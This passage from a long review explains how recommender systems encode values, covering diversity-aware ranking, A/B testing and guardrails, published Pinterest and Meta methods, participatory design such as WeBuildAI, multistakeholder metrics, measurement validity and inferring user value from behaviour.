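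The third step is to consider different product designs. The team could leave the ranking alone and show related articles from other viewpoints below each item, or it could change the ranking itself. Stray and colleagues follow the second option through the remaining steps.

### Why a list is harder to score than an item

In the fourth step, implementation, the team builds its diversity model into the ranking. This is difficult because most rankers score items one at a time, and diversity is a property of a set of articles.

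Suppose a feed has room for two of three columns about a budget. Columns A and B support the government and C opposes it, and their relevance scores are 1.0, 0.95 and 0.8. Ranking the columns separately selects A and B, which both support the government. Lowering B's score would not be a proper fix, because how much B adds depends on what else is in the feed, and B would be a good choice next to C.

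Teams need a shortcut for scoring whole lists instead of individual items, because there are quickly too many possible lists to score them all. To fill ten places from 500 candidate articles, a ranker that scores each article separately makes 500 calculations. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten articles from 500, even before counting the different orders.

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, has published two. He, He and colleagues, who work there, explained in April 2026 how the company composes its home feed after ranking individual Pins. From 2021 it used a determinantal point process, a mathematical model that favours sets whose items are relevant but unlike one another. In a common form of the method, a pair of items with relevance q₁ and q₂ and similarity s gets the value

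q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

If A and B have a similarity of 0.9, the pair has a value of 0.17. If A and C have a similarity of 0.2, that pair has a value of 0.61, so the system chooses it even though C is the least relevant of the three. For larger sets, the value is the determinant of a matrix of the relevance and similarity figures.

In early 2025 Pinterest replaced this with a faster method, sliding spectrum decomposition, which fills the feed from the top down. At each position, the software takes the relevance of every remaining candidate and subtracts a penalty if the candidate's theme has already filled much of the last few positions. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty and, like λ, acts as an exchange rate. The added speed let the engineers compare Pins on more features, including their images, text and how people save them together.

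Teams can use the same mechanism for other values. In mid-2025 Pinterest added a penalty for content with a higher quality risk when other such content appears just above it. Each risky Pin above a candidate adds 1/d to the penalty, where d is how many places up it is. If one risky Pin is directly above a risky candidate and another is three places up, the penalty is 1 + 1/3. The software multiplies this by a weight and subtracts the result from the candidate's score. Pinterest had usually filtered such content out, which sometimes made the feed worse when there was nothing to replace it.

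The news team would have to feed its own measure of productive diversity into the algorithm instead of copying Pinterest's similarity measure. Two columns that argue for and against the same budget share most of their vocabulary and probably a photograph of the same minister. An algorithm using a measure like Pinterest's might treat them as near-duplicates and follow the first column with a recipe instead of the opposing column. The feed would be varied but would lack the diversity the team wanted.

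### What an A/B test leaves open

The fifth step in the synthesis is "evaluate and advocate". The team tries the new ranking on stored data, then runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small random group of users. If the results are good, the company extends the change to more users in stages and may keep some on the old version for comparison.

The test might show diversity up 8% and engagement down 0.6%. For example, 27 feeds in every 100 might now count as productively diverse, instead of 25, while people read for six minutes less in every thousand. According to Stray and colleagues, internal stakeholders then negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss.

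The seven steps contain no rule for that negotiation. Whatever the diversity figure, this change would fail if the company had already limited engagement losses to 0.5% and pass if the limit were 1%. The steps don't determine which limit is right. The team could rerun the test with a smaller weight on diversity and perhaps get a 5% gain in diversity for a 0.2% loss in engagement. A series of such tests would show how much engagement is lost at each level of diversity, but someone would still have to decide which trade-off to accept.

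In this negotiation, the finance department can put a monetary value on 0.6% of engagement, but nobody can do that for two extra diverse feeds in a hundred. The readers who might benefit are also not in the meeting. The team therefore needs a colleague who will argue for the change, which is presumably why the step's name includes advocacy.

The length of a test can also change its result. When Pinterest's engineers removed the diversity component from the home feed, people saved more Pins on the first day but fewer by the second week. A one-day test would have favored removing the component, much as a one-month test would have counted against Facebook's clickbait penalty. In a separate account of removing the determinantal point process, He and colleagues report that a measure of time spent fell by more than 2% after the first week. They add that a narrow feed produces narrow engagement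 data, which trains the system to narrow the feed further. Pinterest wanted diversity because it keeps people coming back, so these results don't show that political diversity would have the same effect.

### Guardrails and monitoring

The sixth step is meant to keep later changes from undoing the gain in diversity. Suppose the company accepts the 0.6% loss and launches, and six months later another team improves the click predictions and unintentionally fills the feeds with one side's columns again. To prevent this, product teams often set up a review process for later changes, which may include numeric guardrails that limit how far those changes may lower the diversity metric. These guardrails differ from the limits in the first step, which keep the diversity project itself from harming engagement and safety.

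A guardrail also has to specify its baseline. If each new change may lower diversity by 1% from its current level, eight changes can erase the 8% gain without breaking the rule. Measuring the limit from the level at launch would prevent this, but the last of the eight teams would be blocked from lowering diversity at all if the other seven had already used up the allowance. Companies have reason to limit the number of guardrails, because each one restricts what other teams can launch.

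In the seventh step, the team monitors the diversity of what people see, since a software fault or a change in the user population can alter it. The team can also keep asking users or raters whether feeds are productively diverse, both to check whether the model has drifted from human judgement and to collect new training data.

All this concerns outputs, the items that appear in the feed, but the original aim was tolerance, an outcome in people's lives. To measure it, the team might survey affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. Stray and colleagues also suggest ethnographic research into what this kind of tolerance means to the people the feed is supposed to influence. If diversity stayed 8% higher for a year and affective polarization did not change, the feed would have met its target, but the assumption that more diversity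 increases tolerance would look wrong. The team would then need to reconsider whether to pursue the goal this way.

### What companies have published since

Stray and colleagues had little published material to work from, and their seven steps do not describe any particular company's process. The diversity project is an illustration, not evidence that a team following the steps will succeed. Recent accounts from Meta and Pinterest allow a partial check of the steps.

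Some platform teams predict how each user would answer a survey question and then rank by the prediction. Stray and colleagues described this method in 2022 as common in industry but almost absent from public research. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives a detailed example. Facebook asks a random sample of people watching Reels, its short videos, how well a video matches their interests. Of the videos that the company's older rules picked out as matches, only 48.3% were matches according to the survey. A new model trained on the answers raised this precision to 63.2%.

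Meta uses the model's prediction both to gather candidates and as another input to the final ranking formula. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), describe another Meta project in enough detail to follow almost every calculation. They asked people on a large video platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. Eight Americans first talked through the question in interviews, to check that people understood it. The team then collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and trained a model to estimate p, the probability that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. The ranking changes as follows:

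- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost, α.
- If p is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − p), so a video with p = 0.28 loses a tenth of β.
- Between the two thresholds, the score stays the same.

The team chose the thresholds so that the model would be right about 80% of the time when it boosts a video and 60% of the time when it demotes one. Over a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%.

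The project was a technical success, but the value it pursued was largely the company's own. Someone who cannot stop watching might truthfully say they are "very likely" to return. The team also tried the question "Was this video worth your time?", which is closer to what a user might care about on reflection. It compared the questions by how much the answers helped a model predict whether people would come back the next day. Answers about returning raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 83%, while answers about worth added nothing. A team that wanted people to feel their time was well spent would have used a different standard and might have kept the question about worth. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test do not establish longer-run value to users.

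The three accounts match the seven steps unevenly.

| Step | Meta | Bakhshi and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended consequences | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Metric | Survey and model | Survey, validity checks and model | Similarity between Pins |
| Product designs | Several stages of the ranking | One | Two algorithms, plus spacing |
| Implementation | Described | Described with formulas | Described with formulas |
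| Evaluation | A/B test, length not given | 14-day A/B test | Removal of the live component |
| Guardrails | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Monitoring | Surveys continue daily | During the test | Not described |

Engineers write about models and test results, so these companies may have looked for unintended consequences or set guardrails without mentioning it. For now, the evidence for those steps is mostly the testimony of the practitioners who wrote the synthesis. Neither Meta account describes a negotiation like the one over the 0.6%. Every change in Meta's published results is favourable, so the company never had to choose publicly between a value and engagement. Projects that forced such a choice are probably less likely to appear on an engineering blog.

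### Criticism of the practice

In the 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues criticise the three-phase practice they found as "fundamentally reactive", because teams deal with problems one at a time and often only after they have spread. Each problem needs its own user research, metric, training data and model, which takes months or years. They doubt that this approach can ever serve billions of people in millions of communities. It also favours the problems that designers and their friends notice, and the designers' own moral views.

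Some of the delay is unavoidable, because a platform team cannot train a classifier for a problem nobody has seen yet. The seven steps help a little. Teams may catch harm from a remedy when they research unintended consequences, and may learn through monitoring that a metric has stopped working. Neither step helps a community whose problem never reached the designers, and the authors list the process for choosing values among the field's open problems.

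Better documentation would at least let outsiders see which problems get attention. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) announced 22 "system cards", which explain in plain language how parts of the two services rank content, some of the predictions they use and the controls they offer. The cards describe the current system but contain little about how it was developed. Cunningham and colleagues found in 2024 that companies had become more open, partly because of leaks, but that much of their practice remained private. They thought surveys about individual items were among the most promising near-term tools, and Meta has since published two examples. They found little public evidence on using broader surveys to steer ranking towards well-being or lower polarization.

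The synthesis proposes a change log in which a company would record the goal of each ranking change, the data it had at the time and what it altered. X's code release of August 2026 includes its engagement weights, but not what X hoped to achieve with them or which test results led X to choose them.

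## Who decides which values count, and how are their views combined?

Publishing the reasons for a ranking change would show outsiders what a company wanted but give them no say in it. *Recommending With, Not For* describes how designers usually work. They spot an opportunity, try their idea on stored data, perhaps show it to a few users, and then run an A/B test. Users mostly evaluate somebody else's design, often without knowing it. They cannot object to the goal through an A/B test, because the test records only the behaviour that the designers chose to measure. The designers' values therefore take priority by default, along with their guesses about what everyone else values.

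In participatory design, which grew out of the Scandinavian labour movement, designers try to share these decisions with the people they affect. *Recommending With, Not For* describes four levels of participatory design. In consultation, designers ask people for their opinions. In involvement, people have more opportunity to contribute to decisions. In participation, they guide the process and may set its agenda, and in co-production they have an equal say in the project's goals and outcomes. The Partnership on AI consultation and the HERMES workshops belong nearer the bottom of this scale, because researchers decided what to do with the answers.

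In a project at the top of the participation scale, the community would first decide whether it needs a recommender at all. It would then decide which items to include, which data to use and how to judge success. Engineers would explain what is technically possible but would not make the final decisions. Giving users sliders for their own feeds gives them much less control, since the company still decides what the sliders adjust.

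### Whom to ask

Multistakeholder evaluation means judging the quality of recommendations for several groups, not just the people who receive them. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* sorts these groups by their position relative to the recommender. On a music service, listeners are the consumers, recording artists are providers and the company is the system stakeholder. A songwriter who earns royalties is upstream of the artist, and the owner of a concert venue is downstream of the listener. Third parties, such as regulators, don't interact with the system but have an interest in how it works.

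The evaluators ask each group about its values and goals, choose metrics for them and, if necessary, combine the metrics into an overall verdict. They also take the metrics back to the groups, to check that a high score goes with results those people consider good. The paper gives a hypothetical metric for whether a service helps an artist build an audience:

m = n / |A|

Here |A| is the number of people who already listen to the artist regularly, and n is the number of people outside that audience who were recommended one of the artist's songs and played it to the end. Suppose a new singer has 200 regular listeners and reaches 50 others, while a star has two million and reaches 100,000 others. The singer scores 0.25 and the star 0.05, even though the star reached 2,000 times as many new people. The singer may find this measure sensible while the star finds it useless, and a team would learn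 that only by asking them.

Companies seldom consult this widely. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* cites research on fairness work in industry that found practitioners usually have little freedom to consult widely, even when they think it would help.

### A vote among models of people

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, put participants' judgements directly into an algorithm. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations such as food pantries and shelters, and has volunteers deliver it. A dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The staff wanted software to rank recipients for each donation, but were unsure how to balance equity (sending food where need is greater) against efficiency (keeping drives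 short).

Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Earlier interviews had shown which factors people thought relevant. The researchers kept eight, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area an organisation serves and the number of weeks since its last donation.

Each participant spent an hour answering 40 to 50 questions of the same form, which described two organisations and asked which should get the donation. Many answered more later, and *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, a theoretical paper on the same project, puts the total at roughly 100 per voter. From these answers, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor. The model for participant i scores an organisation as

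scoreᵢ = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + …

Each x is a factor, such as travel time, and each β is a weight. The score has the same form as a platform's ranking score, except that the weights come from one participant's choices. The model allows for some inconsistency in people's answers. The larger the gap between two organisations' scores, the higher the predicted chance that the participant picks the higher-scoring one.

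Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. They compared a model based on these rules with one trained on their answers, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the trained model. One man preferred his own rules, although they matched only 76% of his answers to new questions, compared with 90% for the trained model. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case choices.

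The two methods could also lead to different conclusions about the same person's values. One employee wrote rules that favoured organisations in poor areas, but choosing between pairs of options made her think about daily operations, and the model trained on those choices gave more weight to travel time. She chose the trained model because it was closer to what mattered in practice. A team that had asked only for written rules would have concluded that she cared most about equity.

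For each donation, the software uses each participant's model to rank all the eligible organisations, then combines the rankings with a Borda count. If there are m organisations, the one in place k of a ranking receives m − k points, and the organisation with the most points comes first. All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. Their average proposal, which the researchers adopted, gave employees 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because only three employees took part, each employee's vote counted more than eight times as much as a donor's. The dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with a note of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

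The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organisation | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

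The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation receives them all. On these figures, 412 Food Rescue could have spread its food more evenly, sent more to poor areas and still shortened the typical drive. But this was a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers work under, and the researchers had not yet put the system into use.

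The test in *WeBuildAI* also cannot show how much participation contributed. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they remembered from recent deliveries, so almost any consistent formula might have spread the food more evenly. Choosing recipients at random produced a Gini index of 32. Showing that participation improved the outcome would have required comparing the participants' weights with weights chosen by engineers alone.

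What the staff learned is better evidence. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied, and one weighted recipients' needs as heavily as travel time. The staff also discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations while others favoured large ones.

### How an extra option can change the winner

A small invented example shows a weakness of the Borda count. Five people with equal votes choose between a pantry near the donor and a shelter in a poorer area. Three prefer the pantry and two prefer the shelter. With two options, each first-place ranking earns one point, so the pantry wins 3 to 2.

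Then somebody adds a second shelter, farther away than the first. The pantry's three supporters rank the new shelter last, and the other two people rank it second, ahead of the pantry.

| Option | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Shelter | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| Distant shelter | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

The first shelter now wins, even though the new option came last and nobody has changed their mind about the first shelter or the pantry. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore affect the result without voting. On a large platform, that would be the team in charge of candidate generation.

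Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is fairly simple, uses each person's whole ranking, and works well when the rankings are only estimates of what people think. Simple majority voting would have kept the pantry ahead of the shelter in this example, but with three or more options majorities can form a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. If a rule for combining rankings of three or more options always gives a complete ranking, respects unanimous preferences and never lets a third option affect the order of two others, it must copy a single voter. Participants mostly liked the Borda count, but three struggled to think of anything to compare it with. One said, "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be."

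A team that combines metrics faces similar choices. Besides weighted totals and minimum requirements, *De-centering the (Traditional) User* describes two other methods. In the first, the team measures how far a system falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of candidate systems for which no other candidate is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. In the second, the team shows experts pairs of results, asks which is better overall, and trains a model on their answers. Someone still has to choose how to measure distance in the first method and which experts to ask in the second.

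Rankings also restrict what people can say. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice. Robertson and colleagues conducted 27 interviews about school enrolment in two US districts, with parents and people who help them, and concluded that the format for stating preferences defines how people can participate. For example, a parent who ranks five schools cannot use the list to ask for a better school nearby. Similarly, the food-donation participants could not give shelters priority over after-school programmes, because the researchers had left out each organisation's type and address for fear of prompting biased answers.

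### The same word for different concerns

Any method of combining views assumes that people mean roughly the same thing when they name a value. Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, checked this on a large Chinese platform that sells local services such as restaurant meals. They interviewed 10 people who build its recommender and 20 who use it. Both groups cared about recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness.

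Practitioners and users differed most clearly over fairness. Practitioners wanted all users to get information of equal quality, but they put much of their effort into fairness between merchants. They worried that a few popular shops would take most of the exposure and that the others would leave the platform. Users thought first about how the platform treated them, and especially whether it charged regular customers more for the same item. Users agreed that equally good merchants deserve equal exposure, but many suspected that shops were buying their places in the list. One user said of newly recommended stores, "I always feel like they are paying a lot of money." So when engineers promote a little-known shop to be fair to it, users may take the recommendation for a paid advertisement.

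Engineers and users also judged accuracy differently. Engineers tested how well a model ranked items a user liked above items the user disliked, then looked at click and purchase rates. Users judged accuracy by things like how long they took to find something good, and some did not care whether an item moved up or down a little. Averages also hide the worst mistakes. One woman said seeing a certain food in her recommendations made her feel so sick that she might eat nothing.

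On privacy, practitioners pointed out that they obtained consent and removed identifying details from the data, but some users objected to the system inferring anything about them at all. On transparency, practitioners added short reasons to the recommendations, such as "delicious", but many users either missed them or found them uninformative.

If both groups had rated the importance of fairness on a five-point scale, as the HERMES participants did, they might have appeared to agree. A team would need to follow such ratings with questions about what people consider unfair.

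Interviews can also remove a value from consideration. Chen and colleagues dropped autonomy and control from their list because participants said little about them. People choosing a restaurant may not care much about controlling the recommender, or they may not miss good controls because they have never had them. The researchers also did not interview merchants, whose exposure the engineers were trying to equalise. All the users were between 20 and 40, and the results may not carry over to other countries.

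### From 25 experts to eight directions for metrics

Monasterium.net is an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025), in *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, asked people connected with the archive how they would judge a recommender for its documents. They selected 25 experts from more than 70 candidates and divided them into five groups of five. The upstream group consisted of archivists, curators and librarians, and the downstream group included publishers and editors. The other three groups represented providers, the system's operators, and consumers such as researchers and students. Each group met for an hour in March 2025.

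The experts disagreed about what the recommender should do. Some wanted it to represent all collections equally, while others wanted it to highlight notable documents. One researcher wanted only the specific charters they were looking for, and another thought historians needed constant challenge. Most rejected popularity as a criterion. A member of the downstream group asked, "Why do I care if the charter is trending or not?" But someone in the system group thought popular items might help newcomers. A provider warned that the existing selection perpetuates the interests of 19th- and early 20th-century scholars, whose choices shaped what is available.

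The researchers noticed that people's concerns tended to follow the stages of a research project, and proposed two directions for metrics at each stage.

| Stage | Direction | What to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Research path quality | Whether a series of recommendations is coherent but leaves room for discovery |
| Discovery | Collection representation | How recommendations are spread across archives, periods and document types |
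| Interaction | Contextual appropriateness | Whether recommendations adapt to a user's expertise and changing questions |
| Interaction | Control effectiveness | Whether users' controls improve the recommendations |
| Integration | Metadata-weighted relevance | Relevance, allowing for poorly described documents |
| Integration | Document relationship insight | Whether users find connections between documents |
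| Impact | Research integration | Whether recommended documents appear in publications or teaching |
| Impact | Cross-stakeholder value alignment | Whether results are balanced across the groups' priorities |

These directions still have to be turned into formulas. Suppose one archive has contributed 9,000 charters and another 1,000, and 20% of recommendations come from the smaller one. That is twice the smaller archive's share if recommendations should be proportional to collection size, but less than half its share if the two archives should be recommended equally. A programmer could implement either version of "collection representation". The first would reduce the smaller archive's recommendations and the second would increase them, so the experts' dispute about equal representation would return as a dispute about which share to measure against.

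The last direction has the same difficulty. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues suggest measuring it by weighting each group's satisfaction, but they do not set the weights. They acknowledge that their sample under-represented non-experts and third parties, that many participants had more than one role, and that someone must still build the metrics and test whether they track what stakeholders find satisfactory. The discussions were still useful in practice, because they showed that most of these experts did not want popularity, which a team copying a shop's recommender would probably have started with.

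### Legitimacy, power and scale

Supporters of participation argue that it makes an algorithm more legitimate as well as better informed. Lee and colleagues cite Boston, where policymakers and developers tried to reduce racial disparities with software that set school start times. The software failed to account for other values and constraints that mattered to the community, people objected, and the city did not adopt it. Consultation might have revealed those constraints before anyone wrote the software.

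At 412 Food Rescue, all participants said the process made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer. But seeing the other groups' models had mixed effects. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after learning that its employees gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, such as poverty and access to food. A donor considered the algorithm fair partly because he had come to know and trust the researchers. That relationship would be hard to reproduce on a platform with a billion users. Perceived fairness is also a weak test of the algorithm itself, since people may feel well treated by a process that produces poor results.

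Small groups work well for discovering values. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* suggests interviewing people until new participants stop raising anything new. Such interviews do not show how common each value is or how much weight it should have in a formula. Employees' 46% share of the food-donation vote was based on the views of about 15 study volunteers.

A study may leave out the people with the most at stake. Nobody who eats the donated food took part in *WeBuildAI*, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to recruit more widely, but people without email, free time or a car would still find it harder to take part.

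Other critics worry that people may participate without gaining any power. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) calls this "participation-washing" and proposes a database of failed participatory projects for others to learn from. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues warn that the term "participation" is vague enough for organisations to co-opt, and want projects to consider who mainly benefits. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which draws on published projects and 12 interviews, notes that it is still hard to tell whether an approach gives people any substantive agency. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies the "brokers" who run such projects and must manage the imbalance of power between data scientists and everyone else.

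A rough test of participants' power is whether they could have changed decisions against the organisers' wishes. In *WeBuildAI*, participants controlled the weights on the factors and the influence of each group, but the researchers chose the factors and the voting rule, and the dispatcher could ignore any recommendation. Their power was limited, but they had considerably more than the Monasterium.net experts or the Chinese platform's users, because researchers interpreted everything those experts and users said.

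The method would be hard to transfer to a large feed. The software took about five seconds to rank recipients for a single donation, and participants had only eight factors to consider. Lee and colleagues accept that algorithms with hundreds of features would need new methods of explanation. They suggest using the models more modestly, to audit an existing algorithm from the perspectives of different groups. *Recommending With, Not For* advises starting with small systems, such as a recommender that an artists' collective might want for its own work. It expects designs for global platforms to emerge from combining many local ones, because no workshop of manageable size could represent all the world's users.

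## How is a value turned into something a computer can measure?

Stakeholders can help choose a recommender's values, but nobody can directly record whether a conversation is healthy or a reader is well informed. Engineers therefore have to derive a number for each value from things a computer can record, such as clicks, survey answers or the words of a post.

Social scientists have the same difficulty when they study intelligence or social class, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends their methods to computer scientists. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish the abstract thing, called a construct, from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces the number. A measurement model links the two and always contains assumptions. For example, a researcher who uses income as a proxy for social class assumes that the two rise together, which is wrong for a wealthy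 artist who earns little. Even measuring height involves choices, such as whether shoes count. Jacobs and Wallach want designers to state such assumptions and test them before anyone relies on the numbers.

This separation also helps people see what they disagree about. COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Critics found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides had different ideas of fairness, so a better formula could not have settled the dispute. The two ways of calculating "collection representation" for the medieval charters conflict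 for the same reason.

### Testing a toxicity score

Twitter's work on "healthy conversation" is a good test case for these methods because one candidate metric was Jigsaw's toxicity score. Jigsaw offers its models to other sites through its Perspective service, which scores the "perceived impact a comment might have on a conversation", according to the official description quoted by the forum software maker Discourse.

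A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the following year, although his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. A toxicity model gives the same text the same score every time, but a platform may have to change models. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active only until 31 December 2026. If a platform switches to another model on 1 January and its average toxicity score falls by a tenth, it cannot tell whether its users have become more polite unless it has already run both models on the same posts.

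Validity is harder to establish. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds, and four of them are especially useful for checking a metric before launch.

**Face validity** means that the scores look plausible. A toxicity score has it if insults score high and thank-you notes score low. This is a weak test, because income would pass it as a measure of social class.

**Content validity** means that the metric covers the whole concept. Twitter's concept of healthy conversation has four parts, and toxicity relates mainly to one of them, receptivity. A team could add measures of the other three, but would then have to decide how to combine the four scores. If it averaged them, a thread whose members agree on no facts could still score 75%. If a healthy conversation needs all four parts, the team should use the lowest score instead.

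**Convergent validity** means that the metric agrees with other measures that there is good reason to trust. The team could ask participants in a sample of threads whether the discussion was worthwhile, then compare their answers with the scores. Agreement with a second toxicity model would be much weaker evidence, because both models may have learned the same mistakes from similar labels.

**Discriminant validity** means that the metric does not also measure something else. Discourse gives the example of an affectionate message containing a swear word. Perspective's standard toxicity model would flag the message at the default threshold, but its "severe toxicity" model would not. The standard score partly measures swearing. Such errors can do serious harm. Some US health systems used patients' costs as a proxy for their medical needs when choosing whom to enrol in special care programmes.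 Black patients tended to have lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

The other three kinds concern the metric's usefulness. A team can check whether the metric predicts related outcomes, such as whether people return to talk to someone they disagreed with, and whether it supports established findings about the concept. The team should also examine the consequences of using it. If a toxicity penalty drives away a community whose members swear at each other affectionately, that counts against the metric even if it is accurate elsewhere.

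No metric passes all these tests completely, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. Knowing which test a metric fails helps a team decide what to keep. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains that an unreliable measure may rest on a sound concept that needs better proxies, while an invalid one may still suit another purpose. For example, a score that mostly detects swearing could be useful on a children's site.

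Recommender researchers seldom go this far. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue that the field still treats behaviour as the truth about what people want. They cite a review in which 32% of the evaluation-focused papers used only one metric. Researchers also routinely treat star ratings as evenly spaced, although the step from one star to two may mean something different from the step from four to five.

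### Why most demoted posts can be harmless

A metric can look accurate and still be wrong about most of the posts it affects. Suppose 2% of posts are harmful. A classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of harmful posts, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it leaves 95% of harmless posts alone. The platform demotes everything the classifier flags. Out of 10,000 posts:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
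|---|---|---|---|
| Demoted | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Left alone | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 demoted posts, or about 27%, are harmful. The classifier wrongly flags a small share of harmless posts, but there are 49 times as many harmless posts as harmful ones. A team could easily miss this if it tested on equal numbers of each, because about 95% of flagged posts would then be harmful. Raising specificity to 99% would help far more than raising sensitivity, since it would cut the wrongly demoted posts from 490 to 98 and raise the harmful share to 65%.

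Whether 27% is acceptable depends on the penalty. The platform demotes 2.7 harmless posts for every harmful one, so the policy is worthwhile only if the benefit of demoting a harmful post is at least 2.7 times the damage of demoting a harmless one. That may be true of a small penalty aimed at violent threats, but it is less likely if the penalty makes a post almost invisible.

The overall figures can also hide which users the errors affect. Suppose a tenth of the harmless posts come from one community, and the model misclassifies 20% of them because of their slang. That community would account for 196 of the 490 wrongly demoted posts, or 40%, and the classifier's overall specificity would still be 95%.

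The same errors distort the metric when a team uses it to track progress. If harmful posts fell by half, from 200 to 100, the classifier would flag 585 posts instead of 670, so the team's dashboard would show a fall of only 13%.

### Inferring value from behaviour

Classifiers of this kind need people to label examples. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a method that relies mainly on ordinary behaviour. They treat value to the user as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise. They then estimate

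P(V = 1 | behaviours)

which is the probability that a user values an item, given everything the user did with it. An operator could rank by this number instead of choosing separate weights for likes, replies and clicks.

Designers cannot infer V from behaviour alone, because people reply out of anger as well as pleasure. The model also needs an anchor, an explicit signal that the designers are willing to assume reflects V. Milli and colleagues applied the method to Twitter's algorithmic notifications, such as "User A just tweeted after a long time". They used the "See less often" button as the anchor, assuming that users never press it on a notification they value.

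A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this assumption can be used to estimate value from button presses. Suppose users value half of all notifications and press "See less often" on 1% of the total. All the presses fall on the half they do not value, so the rate for that half is 2%. Now suppose users press the button on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to. That is a tenth of 2%, which suggests that users did not value about a tenth of those notifications and valued the other 90%.

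The calculation works only if replying does not itself change how likely someone is to press the button. The researchers' simplest model assumed this about every behaviour, and most of its estimates were negative probabilities, which they set to zero. A second model included rules such as having to open a tweet before replying to it, but most behaviours still seemed to be signs that users did not value the notification.

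The researchers found that people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. In the invented example, if people pressed the button on 3% of opened notifications, the simple calculation would give 150% as the share of opened notifications that were unwanted. The final model therefore let the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the person had opened or clicked the notification.

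| Behaviour | Simplest model | Second model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking in the app's notifications tab | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Staying on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |

Each figure is the estimated probability that the user valued the notification, compared with 0.5 before any behaviour is known. The final model can also learn from combinations of behaviours. A long session on Twitter raised the estimate to 0.906 if the user had entered the app through the notification, but the estimate stayed at 0.641 if the user had clicked from inside the app. This makes sense, since someone already in the app may have stayed for other reasons. A weighted sum with one fixed weight for long sessions could not capture that difference.

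The results depend on both the anchor and an assumption about how many notifications users valued. To estimate how people behave when they value a notification, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with those an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of those the algorithm chose. They call this a rough method that needs care, because the algorithm may have been good at attracting clicks for reasons unrelated to value.

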